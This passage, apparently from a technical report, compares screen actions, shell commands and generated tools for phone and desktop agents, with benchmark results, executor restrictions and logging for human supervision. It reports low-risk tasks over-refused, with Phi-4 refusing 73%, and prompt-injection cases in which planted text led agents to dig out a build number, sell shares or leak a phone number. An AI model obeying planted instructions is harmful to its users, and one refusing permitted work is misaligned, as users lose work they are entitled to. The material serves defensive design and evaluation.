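The researchers also warn that a command agent can read private data without the usual permission prompts, and that a cloud-based agent sends whatever it reads to the model's provider. Screenshots can also contain private information, but they show only what is currently on the screen, while a single database query can return years of messages.

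### The damage one wrong action can do

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* describes commands as "far more consequential and irreversible" than screen actions, but does not measure the difference. The file example shows the reason. If the model leaves the file name out of the second command and writes an asterisk instead, it deletes every file in the Movies folder:

```
adb shell rm /sdcard/Movies/*
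```

The `rm` command usually deletes files without asking for confirmation or moving them to a recycle bin. A screen agent could select and delete the same files, but it would need several actions and would usually see a warning. It would also get a new screenshot after each action, giving it more chances to notice a mistake.

The failure analysis includes both kinds of damage. In 0.8% of command agents' classified failures, the agent deleted an entire folder, cleared all of an app's data or emptied more of a database than the task required. In 4.5% of screen agents' classified failures, the agent chose the wrong item to delete or move, or handled only the first of several.

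Blanket commands are the rarer error, but they can still do more harm. Suppose each wrong choice on the screen destroys one file and each blanket command destroys a folder of 200, a number chosen only for illustration. In 1,000 failed runs, the screen agents would lose at most 45 files and the command agents 1,600. At these error rates, the command agents lose more whenever a blanket command destroys more than about six files.

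An agent limited to screen actions can still do serious damage. A few taps in the settings can erase an app's data or reset the phone, and one tap can send a payment that the user can't recover. The difference in potential damage between screen actions and shell commands is greatest for operations on many items, where commands also have their largest speed advantage.

The 0.8% figure may also be too low, because it includes only runs that failed their check. One of the 45 new tasks is to delete all expenses under one dollar. Its check counts how many such expenses remain, so an agent that deleted every expense in the app would pass.

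## Adding commands and tools to the screen actions

A mixed action list includes both screen actions and commands, so the model can choose between them at every step. For example, it could set an alarm with a command, check the next screenshot, and tap the switch if the alarm is off.

Developers can extend the list with named tools or with an open shell. In the five-action example, the two additions might look like this:

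```
{"action": "set_alarm", "hour": 7, "minute": 0}
{"action": "shell", "command": "am start -a android.intent.action.SET_ALARM ..."}
```

*Set alarm* is a named tool for which a developer has written the code, so the model supplies only the hour and the minute. Adding the tool to the action list gives the model a larger action, but the vocabulary is still fixed. The tool has 1,440 valid calls, one for each minute of the day, which is far fewer than *tap* has. The executor can also reject a call with an hour of 25.

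The *shell* action also adds only one name to the list, but its text field accepts any command. A schema can check that the field contains text, but not that the command is harmless.

A tool with a fixed name can still be open-ended. The *sql* tool described in the previous section, for example, accepts any database query. A tool that renames a playlist is closed only if its code never runs the new name as part of a command.

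### DroidTool: one model, several action lists

Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions*, present DroidTool, a system in which a language model writes named tools for a phone agent. They tested four versions of the agent, all using Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 335 tasks. These came from AndroidWorld, from B-MoCA, which includes many tasks about app settings, and from MobileSafetyBench, which scores safe behaviour in risky tasks and completion in harmless ones. The results are averages of three runs:

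| What the agent could use | AndroidWorld | B-MoCA | MobileSafetyBench | All tasks | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen actions | 69.83% | 78.71% | 75.67% | 74.73% | 8.13 |
| Screen actions, with written advice | 66.67% | 76.19% | 71.33% | 71.44% | 8.31 |
| Screen actions and a command line | 74.43% | 80.39% | 76.00% | 77.01% | 7.83 |
| Screen actions and generated tools | 77.30% | 82.35% | 77.67% | 79.20% | 6.50 |

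Adding the tools raised overall success by 4.47 points, or about 15 tasks. The standard deviation between runs was 0.62 points without the tools and 1.53 with them, so chance does not easily explain the gain. The evidence that tools are better than a command line is weaker, because the difference was only 2.19 points and the command-line version had a standard deviation of 2.44. The tools did save more steps than the command line, and the step counts varied little between runs.

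On MobileSafetyBench, the tools added two points, which is within the reported spread of 2.08 points for screen actions and 3.21 for the tools. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the larger list made the agent safer or less safe.

Much of the overall gain may come from shorter runs. If accuracy per step stayed the same, the pⁿ formula predicts that cutting the average run from 8.13 to 6.50 steps would raise success from 74.7% to 79.2%, which is the measured result. A match this close is partly luck, because the formula's assumptions don't hold exactly. The tools saved the most steps in tasks such as setting an alarm, where they removed more than ten.

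The agent made about 517 tool calls per run, or 1.5 per task, so it still did most of its work on the screen.

### How the tools are made

DroidTool starts from a document that human experts write for each app, describing where the app keeps its data and how it encodes the data. The Clock app, for example, stores the days on which an alarm repeats as a single number, with one binary digit per day. An agent with only a shell would have to work out this encoding before it could set a weekday alarm. With a named tool, the agent can give the days, and the tool's code encodes them.

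A series of model calls then turns the document into tools:

1. The first call proposes groups of related tools, such as creating, reading, changing and deleting a note.
2. The second specifies each tool's inputs, outputs and storage location.
3. The third writes the tools as Python functions. Ordinary software checks the code's syntax and compares it with the specification.
4. The fourth writes tests, which the software runs on an emulated phone.
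5. The fifth repairs tools that fail, and the software tests them again until they pass or reach a limit on attempts.

The software adds the tools that pass to the agent's action list. The agent receives their names, inputs, outputs and short descriptions.

The instructions for writing the functions also include safeguards. If a request to delete a note matches several notes, the function should return an error unless its specification allows it to delete more than one, and it should refuse any broad deletion that the specification does not permit. A shell command with a misplaced asterisk has no such check. Because the safeguards are instructions to a model, a generated function could still omit them.

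Like the command agents in the previous section, the tools can use root access, so the improvement may be smaller on an ordinary phone.

### Why DroidTool tests related tools together

Testing a tool that deletes notes requires a note to delete, so DroidTool tests related tools in sequence. One tool creates a note, another reads it to confirm that it exists, and a third deletes it using the identifier that the first returned.

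Lee and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods, starting from 121 proposed tools:

| Test method | Tools that passed | Tool calls per run | Calls without an execution error | Benchmark success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each tool alone, with simulated replies from the phone | 101 | 369 | 74.86% | 78.61% |
| Each tool alone, on an emulated phone | 82 | 344 | 78.76% | 76.22% |
| Related tools in sequence, on an emulated phone | 113 | 517 | 90.20% | 79.20% |

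Simulated replies can hide a fault because they may match what whoever wrote the test expected instead of what Android would return. Testing a tool alone on an emulated phone exposes such faults, but a working tool may also fail this test because the data it needs are missing. Testing tools in a sequence supplies those data, so a failure is more likely to come from a fault that the repair step can fix.

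The improvement in tool calls had little effect on task completion. The share of calls without an error was 15 points higher than with simulated testing, but benchmark success was only 0.6 points higher, which is within the variation between runs. One likely reason is that the agent can switch to the screen when a tool returns an error. The 90.20% figure also counts any call that finishes without an error, even if it changes the wrong thing.

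### Results on desktop computers

Four studies of desktop agents compared the same model with and without extra actions. *UltraCUA* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added named tools, such as one that fills many spreadsheet cells at once. *MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used tools that ten open-source applications offer through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to software. *HybridCUA* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) and *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added an open shell.

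| Study | Model and test | Without the extra actions | With them | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | UltraCUA-7B on OSWorld | 25.1% | 27.0% | 9.2 → 8.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | o3 with a grounding model on OSWorld | 44.0% | 48.2% | 15.5 → 13.2 |
| Yan and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 201 tasks | 70.65% | 75.12% | not given |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B on OSWorld, before training | 38.8% | 18.4% | 31.6 → 22.1 |
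| Chen and colleagues | the same model after training | 50.4% | 53.6% | 22.1 → 14.0 |
| Yu and colleagues | CUA-Master-27B on WeaveBench (average score) | 6.6 | 43.9 | 23.8% fewer |
| Yu and colleagues | CUA-Master-27B on Agents' Last Exam | 5.9% | 25.0% | 26.7% fewer |

The UltraCUA comparison shows why measuring the effect of tools requires testing the same trained model with and without them. UltraCUA-7B scored 27.0% with tools, compared with 23.4% for the model it was based on. But UltraCUA-7B scored 25.1% without tools, so almost half of the improvement came from training.

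In MCPWorld, the version of the agent without MCP tools could run shell commands as well as use the screen, so the study measures what named tools add to an agent that already has both. With the tools, the agent completed nine more tasks, seven of them among the 45 that take a person more than ten steps. There was no gain on tasks of up to five steps.

The 300-second time limit may explain much of this result. About 11 of the failures without MCP tools came from running out of time, compared with one when the tools were available. A user who could wait longer might see less difference in success, but would still finish tasks faster with the tools.

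MCPWorld also shows why the screen actions should stay on the list. With MCP tools alone, the agent completed only 53.23% of the tasks, and almost half of its failures occurred because no tool covered what it needed.

The gains for CUA-Master are much larger because of the choice of tasks. WeaveBench tests work that combines interfaces, such as processing files with commands and inspecting the result in an application. The model scored 6.6 with only the screen, 11.5 with only the shell, and 43.9 with both. Choosing the better single interface for each task would have scored at most 18.1, so most of the 43.9 depended on combining the two. On OSWorld 2.0, where agents normally use only the screen, Yu and colleagues describe the mixed version's scores as merely "competitive", although it took 43.8% fewer steps.

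### A shell can make an untrained agent worse

Before training, Qwen3.5-9B completed fewer than half as many tasks with a shell as without one. Its runs also became shorter, which Chen and colleagues interpret as early failure rather than efficiency. Four other agents scored between 2.5 and 11.5 points lower with a shell. One of them, EvoCUA-32B, used the shell in only 0.15% of its steps.

The researchers then trained two versions of Qwen3.5-9B, one with screen actions only and one with the shell as well. Both learned from similar amounts of recorded work and practised on the same 3,000 tasks. The version with the shell scored 3.2 points higher, or about 12 OSWorld tasks, and needed 14.0 steps instead of 22.1.

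To teach the model when to use the shell, the researchers first ran each practice task 16 times with only the screen, 16 with only the shell and 16 with both. They used the results to label tasks on which the shell had a clear advantage. The model then received a small extra reward when it succeeded and its choice to use or avoid the shell matched the label. It also received a penalty for each command that caused an execution error. With this penalty, 11.5% of commands caused errors, compared with 16.5% without it, but the success rate was almost the same.

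After training, the model used the shell for 84% of its steps in operating-system tasks and the screen for 74% of its steps in Chrome. A different agent without this training also adapted to the application. Bash commands made up 54.0% of its actions in operating-system tasks, while screen actions made up 86.8% in Chrome (Li, Paik and Sui, 2026, *LocalLSTC*).

The format of the action list also mattered. Chen and colleagues trained one version with separate tools for the screen and the shell, and another that wrote every action as a shell command, so that even a click was a line of Python inside the command. The shell-only version scored 46.0%, compared with 38.8% for the version with separate tools.

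The better-scoring format largely gives up the fixed action vocabulary. Its only actions are *bash*, *wait*, *terminate* and *answer*. These names don't distinguish clicking a button from deleting a folder, so the executor would have to inspect the code to determine which the agent is about to do. The comparison covers one small model trained on one set of recordings, so larger models may not need this format.

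### Web agents: who made the tools matters

Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool Illusion*, challenge the idea that tools generally help. They tested five models on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real kinds of website, such as a shop and a discussion forum. The agents could click and type in the browser, with or without one of three tool collections. The table shows success rates without and with the tools:

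| Model | Tools made by people | Tools written by GPT-4o | Tools written by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5% → 49.9% | 39.2% → 37.4% | 52.9% → 50.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26.2% → 42.7% | 32.8% → 30.4% | 44.5% → 46.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.3% → 38.9% | 26.0% → 27.3% | 46.2% → 46.0% |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 16.6% → 31.2% | 23.6% → 22.9% | 35.3% → 40.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.1% → 22.5% | 11.0% → 13.1% | 24.4% → 28.6% |

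The human-made tools helped every model, but the model-written ones consistently helped only models clearly weaker than the model that wrote them. GPT-5 did slightly worse with both model-written collections. Lou and colleagues conclude that such tools transfer the stronger model's skill to the weaker one. In a smaller test on two websites, tools that GPT-5 wrote for itself raised its score by about one point.

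The starting scores differ because each collection came with its own agent software. GPT-5 gained 13.4 points from the human-made tools but still scored lower than it did without tools in the third set-up. The software with the human-made tools originally gave the model no screenshots. When the researchers added screenshots on one website, the gain from tools fell from 10.9 to 6.0 points. Tools may therefore help partly by compensating for weak browser control.

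In DroidTool, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote tools that improved its own results, which seems to contradict the finding about model-written tools. But like the human-made tools, these changed app data directly, using people's descriptions of how each app stores its data. The model-written web tools mostly replayed sequences of browser actions or shortened them by going straight to a web address. Testing on an emulated phone may also have helped DroidTool. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results don't show which factor mattered most.

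A large tool collection can make an agent less efficient. The human-made collection averaged 437 tools per website. The agent took more steps with it than without it, partly because it had to search for the right tool, and used many more tokens. The collection made by GPT-5-mini had only eight tools per website and was the only one that reduced the number of steps.

GPT-4o had written 88 tools per website, but agents never called many of them. Some were too specific, such as one that searched for products and marked them as on sale. An agent can use a plain *search* tool in many more tasks. Lou and colleagues recommend limiting tools to fixed, repeatable operations and letting the agent make decisions that depend on the current page.

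For a large collection, the software can also load details only when the agent needs them. In PhoneHarness, the phone agent from the previous section, the prompt contains a short index of subjects such as email and maps, and the agent requests the full instructions for one of them.

### New ways to go wrong

An agent that can use commands and tools as well as screen actions may choose the wrong interface. In *PhoneHarness*, however, Li and colleagues found that a mixed system passed 75.0% of 124 tasks, while a phone agent based on the same model, Seed2.0-Pro, passed 62.1%. The mixed system's advantage was largest on tasks that involved tools such as email or web search, where it scored 74.3% against 28.6%.

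But on 30 tasks that required operating a single app's screen, the mixed system passed only 63.3%, compared with 76.7% for the model alone. The difference is four tasks, so chance may have contributed. The system's design could also explain the lower score. One copy of the model plans the task and hands parts of it to a second copy that operates the screen, and the instructions may leave out information the second copy needs.

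Training can make an agent more selective about using tools. During reinforcement learning, UltraCUA received a bonus for successful runs that used a tool, but no bonus for failed ones. The number of failed tasks in which it called tools fell from 122 to 66, and it used tools less overall. Adding tools that UltraCUA had not seen in training raised its success rate by only half a point and made the average run slightly longer.

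Another error is to trust a tool's success message without checking its effect. According to the documentation for PhotoNote, an app with posts, comments and likes, deleting a post may also require deleting its comments and likes and updating the totals. A tool that deletes only the post could return `success: true` and leave the app's data inconsistent. In DroidTool's tests, a matching *read* tool might miss the problem because it looks only for the post. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not automatically check the tools' effects on the screen.

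Agents that have both screen actions and commands or tools can look at the screen, but may not do so. The trained HybridCUA model used the shell for 98.4% of the steps in which it verified a result. Checking through the shell works well for the font size in a saved document, but not for a message that the app failed to display.

What the screen shows can also differ from the stored data. If an agent uses a command to change a document that is open in a word processor, the window may still show the old version. An agent that relies on the screenshot may repeat the change, and saving from that window could overwrite the command's change. This is one reason DroidTool's instructions require a tool to stop an app before replacing its private files.

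*LocalLSTC* describes a final check that combines screenshots, text output and information from the applications. Removing it lowered success on OSWorld from 47.6% to 44.7%. The version without the check ran only once, so the difference may be due to chance.

Updates can break tools as well. A DroidTool function may depend on the name of a database table, and a web tool on a particular button. DroidTool's functions are supposed to check the current structure where necessary and return an error if they can't find what they need, so that the agent can use the screen instead. A failure is harder to notice if the old file still exists but the updated app no longer reads it, because the function can write to the file without an error. Benchmarks usually keep the same version of each app, so their scores don't reflect the work of repairing tools after updates.

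### When the larger list pays

The extra actions are most useful when they replace many screen actions and the agent can use them reliably. As a rough estimate from HybridCUA's results, the earlier formula for equally good lists allows the error rate per step to rise from 3.1% to 4.8% before the added errors cancel the benefit of shorter runs. The mixed version's success rate corresponds to an error rate of about 4.4%, so the extra actions helped slightly. Before training, its error rate was far above the 4.8% limit.

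For a phone agent that often sets alarms, a tested *set alarm* tool is a good addition. It replaces nine steps with one, works for any alarm time and leaves a result that the agent can check on the screen. A tool for one rarely used menu saves few steps overall and makes the list of actions longer for every other task.

An open shell makes more sense for varied work with files, where developers can't predict every operation. It also removes the main limit that a fixed vocabulary places on the agent. If a few named tools cover most of that work, developers can get much of the speed without letting the model write arbitrary commands.

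## What a short action list does and does not prevent

A model cannot run a command directly if its list has no *shell* action. But the list controls only the text that the model may write as an action. The action's effect depends on what is on the screen when the executor carries it out.

### One tap on two screens

In the alarm example, the model opens the dial for a new alarm with this object:

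```
{"action": "tap", "x": 540, "y": 2000}
```

Now suppose that a banking app is open instead. It shows a completed transfer form, with a Send button in the same place.

| | Clock app | Banking app |
|---|---|---|
| What the model writes | a tap at (540, 2000) | a tap at (540, 2000) |
| Format check | passes | passes |
| What is at that point | the plus button | the Send button |
| Effect | a dial opens | the bank transfers the money |
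| How to undo it | tap Cancel | perhaps not at all |

No schema can allow one tap and block another when their action objects are identical. Depending on the screen, the same tap could give an app access to the microphone or delete a photo album.

An agent can also do harm while carrying out an ordinary request. FreedomIntelligence's *MyPhoneBench*, a privacy test with 300 tasks in ten imitation Android apps, describes an agent that was ordering a hamburger. Using only taps and typing, the agent took the user's phone number without permission, entered a code from a text message, turned on persistent login and put the number into a marketing pop-up.

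### Typing into a terminal

The effect of typing also depends on what is on the screen. In a note, `{"action": "type", "text": "ls"}` adds two letters. In a terminal window, the same action followed by Enter lists the files in the current folder. If the agent can open a terminal, it can use *type* to do much of what a *shell* action would allow, even though the developer left that action out.

In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined how much of the work in OSWorld's 361 desktop tasks an agent could do with terminal commands and scripts. About 15% of the tasks needed only a terminal. In another 30%, terminal commands and Python scripts could replace much of the work on the screen. For example, filling every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it takes many clicks but only a short script. One reviewer classified all the tasks, and another checked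 a random sample.

Epoch AI also saw agents install Python packages even though they had no code tool. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in a task that involved collecting contact details from several documents into a table. The reviewers did not count how often this happened.

A newer experiment suggests that commands can now reach more of the benchmark. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that received the tasks of OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, without any special software for controlling the screen:

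| Model | Coding agent | Coding agent, after an audit of the results | Screen agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 71.8% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.9% | 68.5% | 78.0% |

The coding agents started with a command line, but a screen agent would first have to open a terminal. The figures therefore indicate how much an agent could do through a terminal, but they don't measure how often screen agents use one.

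Leaderboards don't settle that question either. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% without "coding actions". That label means the agent had no separate channel for code, but it could still have typed commands into a terminal window.

A user or an agent can install a terminal app on most phones. On Android, commands typed into it run with that app's permissions, so they normally can't read other apps' private files. The operating system enforces this limit regardless of what is on the action list.

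### Instructions planted on the screen

A short action list does not prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a message, a web page or a calendar entry. The user's request and the screen contents both reach the model as input, so the model may treat a sentence in a stranger's message as part of its task. The agent can then carry out the planted instruction with the taps and typing it already has.

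Many phone agents also read Android's accessibility tree, a text description of the screen meant mainly for assistive software. An app can put text there that the user doesn't see. According to *MobileProbe* (2026), Android's separation of apps largely prevents an ordinary app from hiding such text inside another app. But someone can still send the user a message that the agent will read.

Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026), in *Not an A11y*, tested this on real Android phones with two agent programs and two open-weight models. The user's request was harmless, such as summarising a shopping list. In most runs, text planted in a note, notification, web page or similar place told the agent to open the phone's settings, find the build number and include it in its answer. In one variant, the researchers altered a stored guide that the agent consulted while planning. Across 420 runs, the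 results were:

| Agent program | Model | Carried out the planted instruction | Took at least one action towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileRun | Gemma 4 31B | 82.2% | 88.9% |
| MobileRun | Qwen3.6 35B | 54.4% | 56.1% |
| Mobile-Use | Gemma 4 31B | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Mobile-Use | Qwen3.6 35B | 15.0% | 27.5% |

Finding a build number takes only a few ordinary screen actions. It is also harmless, so an agent that obeys an instruction to find one might still refuse to send money. Each setting had only five runs, and Deivasigamani and colleagues present the rates as descriptions of these set-ups rather than precise estimates. Giving the agent screenshots as well as the accessibility tree did not reliably protect it from the attacks. In MobileRun with Gemma, adding screenshots lowered the attack success rate from 89% to 62% when the agent planned first, but raised it from 85% to 90% when it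 didn't.

Larger commercial models resist prompt injection better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and then hid it from the user in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers regard these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

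The competition included three kinds of agent:

| Kind of agent | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Calls tools | 4.82% |
| Operates a screen | 3.13% |
| Writes and runs code | 2.51% |

The coding agents had the lowest rate even though they could run commands. The scenarios differed between the groups, and the screen scenarios excluded three models that cannot process images, so the table can't be used to rank the interfaces. But nothing in it suggests that a list of screen actions protects an agent from planted instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost twice as vulnerable when it operated a screen (16.2%) as when it called tools (8.9%).

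A low success rate per attempt can also be misleading, because attackers can try again. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a screen-operated system. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If attempts were independent, 24 would give a 99% chance of success, so some test cases probably resisted however often the attacker tried. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

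More recent results are better. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports no successes in 140 multi-step browser attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 resisted the attacks in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. With samples this small, the true success rate for attacks of the same kind could still be about 2%, and new kinds of attack may succeed more often. In a test by Gray Swan, the security firm that hosted the competition, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

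Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 remained resistant even with a minimal prompt, which suggests that their resistance comes from training. A developer who replaces such a model with a small open one may lose this protection even if the action list stays the same.

### MobileSafetyBench: the same request with different contents

*MobileSafetyBench* (Lee, Hahm and colleagues, 2024) tests whether phone agents notice when an ordinary action would be harmful. The current version, from 2026, has 250 tasks on emulated Android phones: 100 everyday tasks with little risk, 100 with a serious risk, and 50 with planted instructions. The agents can tap, swipe and type, and they can also refuse a task or ask the user for consent.

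Some tasks come in pairs with the same instruction. In one pair, the user asks the agent to share an image by Bluetooth, but the image is harmless in the first task and shows credit card details in the second. The agent could use the same taps for both, so only the contents of the image indicate that it should stop in the second task.

The benchmark counts how often agents complete a task and how often they refuse it or ask for consent. A good agent completes most low-risk tasks and refuses most high-risk ones:

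| Model | Low-risk tasks completed | High-risk tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% | 64% |
| Phi-4 | 3% | 67% |

Phi-4 refused 73% of the low-risk tasks, so its apparent caution in the last column was not specific to high-risk tasks. GPT-5 had the best balance of the ten models in the main comparison. None of the agents refused more than 70% of the high-risk tasks.

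The agents often failed to act on risks that their models could recognise. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o about the risky content on its own, the model detected 92% of the risks. As an agent, it refused or asked for consent in only 36% of the cases. A prompt that made it consider safety before each action raised its refusal rate on high-risk tasks from 6% to 36%, while its performance on low-risk tasks fell only from 84% to 82%.

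Reasoning also helped, but it made responses slower. In a smaller test that excluded risks visible only in images, OpenAI's o1 refused 86% of high-risk tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-4o with the same safety prompt. Each response took o1 25.6 seconds and GPT-4o 4.7 seconds.

GPT-4o protected the user in 3 of 50 tasks with planted instructions, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 15. In one example, the user asked the agent to check a text message that contained an instruction to sell shares, and the agent sold them. These three models are old, and the newer browser results suggest that current models would do much better.

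An agent may avoid harm only because it is incapable of causing it, as when it fails to share a credit card because it can't find the Share button. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* introduces PhoneSafety, a test of 700 risky moments from phone use in more than 130 apps. It records whether the model takes the safe action, takes the unsafe one or does nothing useful. If a weak agent passes a safety test mainly by getting stuck, a more capable model with the same action list could cause harm that the weaker one could not.

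### Limits that apply to the effect

Developers can restrict what an action does, as well as how the model writes it:

| Limit | What it stops | What it misses | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an action from the list | One kind of input | Other ways to the same result | Tasks that need that input, such as moving a slider by dragging |
| Allowing clicks on one named control | Clicks anywhere else | A control that does more than its label suggests | Almost anything else, including closing a pop-up |
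| Listing permitted apps or sites | Opening a banking app or a terminal | Harm inside a permitted app | Tasks that lead to an unexpected site |
| Blocking keys | Shortcuts, such as one that opens a terminal | The same command in a menu | Legitimate shortcuts, such as copy and paste |
| Using a separate account | Access to the user's own files and logins | Damage to whatever the separate account contains | Tasks that need the user's own accounts |
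| Withholding system permissions | Forbidden access by any route | Access that the agent can grant itself by tapping Allow | Tasks that need the permission |

The phone example in Google Cloud's developer guide, *Computer Use model and tool*, starts from a list of 13 browser actions. It excludes eight, including *navigate*, *drag and drop* and key combinations, and adds *open app*, *long press* and *go home*. Without *navigate*, the model can't open a web address in one action, but it can still open Chrome, tap the address bar and type the address.

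Even without the *type* action, an agent on a phone can enter text by tapping the on-screen keyboard. Removing an action therefore works best when the device offers no other way to do the same thing. The executor should also reject the removed action. Google's sample executor performs only the actions it has code for and records any other as "unknown_function".

In an OpenAI example, the agent has to reveal the pickup details for a parcel on a small test page. The executor permits only screenshots and a plain left click on "Show pickup details". For each click, it gets the control's rectangle from the browser and checks that the click point lies inside. It repeats the check just before clicking, in case the page has changed. The browser also blocks all network requests.

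Tying the action to a particular button means a tap meant for one screen can't land on another. A similar executor on a real website would also need to check that nothing covers the button, because the button's rectangle gives its position even when a pop-up is on top, and the click would hit the pop-up. Like numbering the elements on the screen, this method needs a list of controls, which many games and maps don't provide.

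**Permitted apps and sites.** Google Cloud recommends at least a list of forbidden websites and describes a list of permitted ones as more secure. On a phone, the executor can check which app is open before each action. In the tests by Deivasigamani and colleagues, summarizing a note required only the notes app, so permitting only that app would have kept the agent out of the settings.

The same list would not stop harm within the permitted app. In the competition, the organisers chose harmful actions that were close to the agent's task, such as marking an important email as read while sorting the inbox. The agent needs access to the email app to do its job, so the developer would need a rule about that specific action.

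In the desktop exercise described earlier, OpenAI's executor accepts only one fixed note, Select All and Save, so it blocks typed terminal commands as well as other keyboard shortcuts. This rule would be useless for a general assistant, which has to write messages that nobody knows in advance. The assistant's developer could block only certain key combinations, but the agent might then find the same functions in a menu.

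OpenAI runs its sample desktop as an ordinary user in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. The container has no access to outside sites or to the user's personal files or passwords. If an agent opens a terminal there and deletes everything it can, the user's own documents are safe. But the agent also can't answer the user's email. Giving it a login for the mailbox would let it do that, but it could then also delete or send the wrong message.

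Operating system permissions can block access to a file, a camera or an account, whether the request comes from a tap or a command. This is a stronger limit than a short action list. On phones, however, the system usually treats the agent's taps like the user's, so the agent may be able to tap Allow when a permission request appears. Developers can prevent this by having the executor block the agent's taps on that screen or by requiring a fingerprint. Either way, the user has to be present whenever the task needs a new permission.

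Developers can also turn on a Google filter that checks screenshots for planted instructions. If the filter misses an instruction, it does not restrict what the agent can do, unlike the limits in the table. The next section discusses another safeguard, asking the user to confirm risky actions.

### A small executor is easier to check

The best argument for a short list is that developers can examine almost all of the software behind it. An executor for the five-action list has five operations, and each can be tested separately. *Tap* takes two whole-number coordinates that must fall on the screen, so developers can test the corners, a point just outside the screen and a missing coordinate. A reviewer can also confirm that text from *type* never reaches a shell.

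An open shell has no comparable boundary, because the model can start any program its account is allowed to run, and one program can start another. A filter that blocks `rm` by name still leaves other ways to delete a file. Restricting the programming language doesn't solve the problem either. OpenAI warns that neither Node.js's *vm* module nor limits on Python's global variables form a security boundary, and tells developers to run generated code in a disposable container or virtual machine.

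A short list also makes it possible to test without a model. OpenAI's booking demo includes a rehearsal that uses preset choices to fill in a fictional reservation in a real browser, then checks what was saved. A developer can repeat the rehearsal after every change to the executor. During a real run, the executor can check each action separately and record it with a screenshot, whereas a single script can perform many actions.

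This argument is based on how the software is built, not on a measured difference in harm. Small executors still contain errors, such as the missing coordinate conversion in WebFovea and the parsing faults that Shao and colleagues found. But errors in a small program are easier to isolate, because a developer can send it a known action and compare the result with the expected one.

The audit also covers only the executor. It can show that a tap at (540, 2000) reaches that point on the phone, but not what every app will do in response. To predict the effect, the developer also has to limit which apps and controls the agent can use, or choose the complete actions in advance.

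OpenAI offers a mode for the second approach, called Decisions. The developer specifies every option in full, and the model only picks one. For example, the options might be to send a customer's request to billing, to technical support or for review. A reviewer can check each effect before the agent runs, but the agent can't handle anything the developer did not foresee. For operating a computer with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends the opposite design, in which the model writes code. It still offers the list of screen actions as an alternative.

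The choice between a short action list and shell access depends partly on what the agent can reach. In a disposable container without a network connection or passwords, a shell command can destroy only the files in that container. On a phone with a banking app open and logged in, an agent limited to five gestures may still be able to send the user's money.

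## How people supervise and interrupt the agent

If an agent needs access to something valuable, such as the user's bank account, a person can check its actions before the device performs them. Screen actions suit this kind of supervision because each step normally produces one action, and the executor has a screenshot from before it and takes another afterwards. After receiving an action, the executor can wait for a person to approve or refuse it.

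In the alarm example, the agent takes nine actions before it stops, and the user could refuse any of them. If the agent was about to tap the 8 on the hour dial instead of the 7, the user could reject the tap before it changed anything on the phone.

### What a log of taps leaves out

The action itself says very little about its effect. The tap on the plus button might leave this line in a log:

```
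09:14:22  tap x=540 y=2000
```

The bank transfer in the previous section would leave the same line with a different time. A more useful entry adds the screen and the purpose:

```
09:14:22  tap x=540 y=2000
          app      Clock
          element  button "Add alarm"
          intent   "Open the dial for a new alarm."
          before   0007a.png
          after    0007b.png
```

The executor can record the app, the screenshots and the name of the element without help from the model. The intent is the least reliable line because the model writes it, and if the model has misread the screen, the intent will contain the same mistake. If the intent mentions an alarm but the recorded element is a Send button, the reviewer should rely on the element name.

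Google advises developers using its computer-use tool to log the prompts, screenshots, actions the model suggested, safety responses and actions the program executed. Suggested and executed actions need separate entries because the software in between can change them. In WebFovea, the clicks were wrong even though the model's coordinates were right, so a log of the model's output alone would not have shown the fault.

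A written description can also mislead. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, which lets users watch and correct an agent that operates a browser, runs code and handles files. One participant ordered garlic puffs and fries along with a pizza. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

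### Reading a tap and reading a command

A shell command often gives a reviewer more information than a tap. Someone who knows that `rm` deletes files can read `rm /sdcard/Movies/backup_funny_zebra.mp4` and know what will happen without seeing the phone. A reviewer can also search a long log for `rm`. The screen agent takes seven steps to delete the same file, and its log contains mostly coordinates. The file's name appears there only if the agent types it into a search field.

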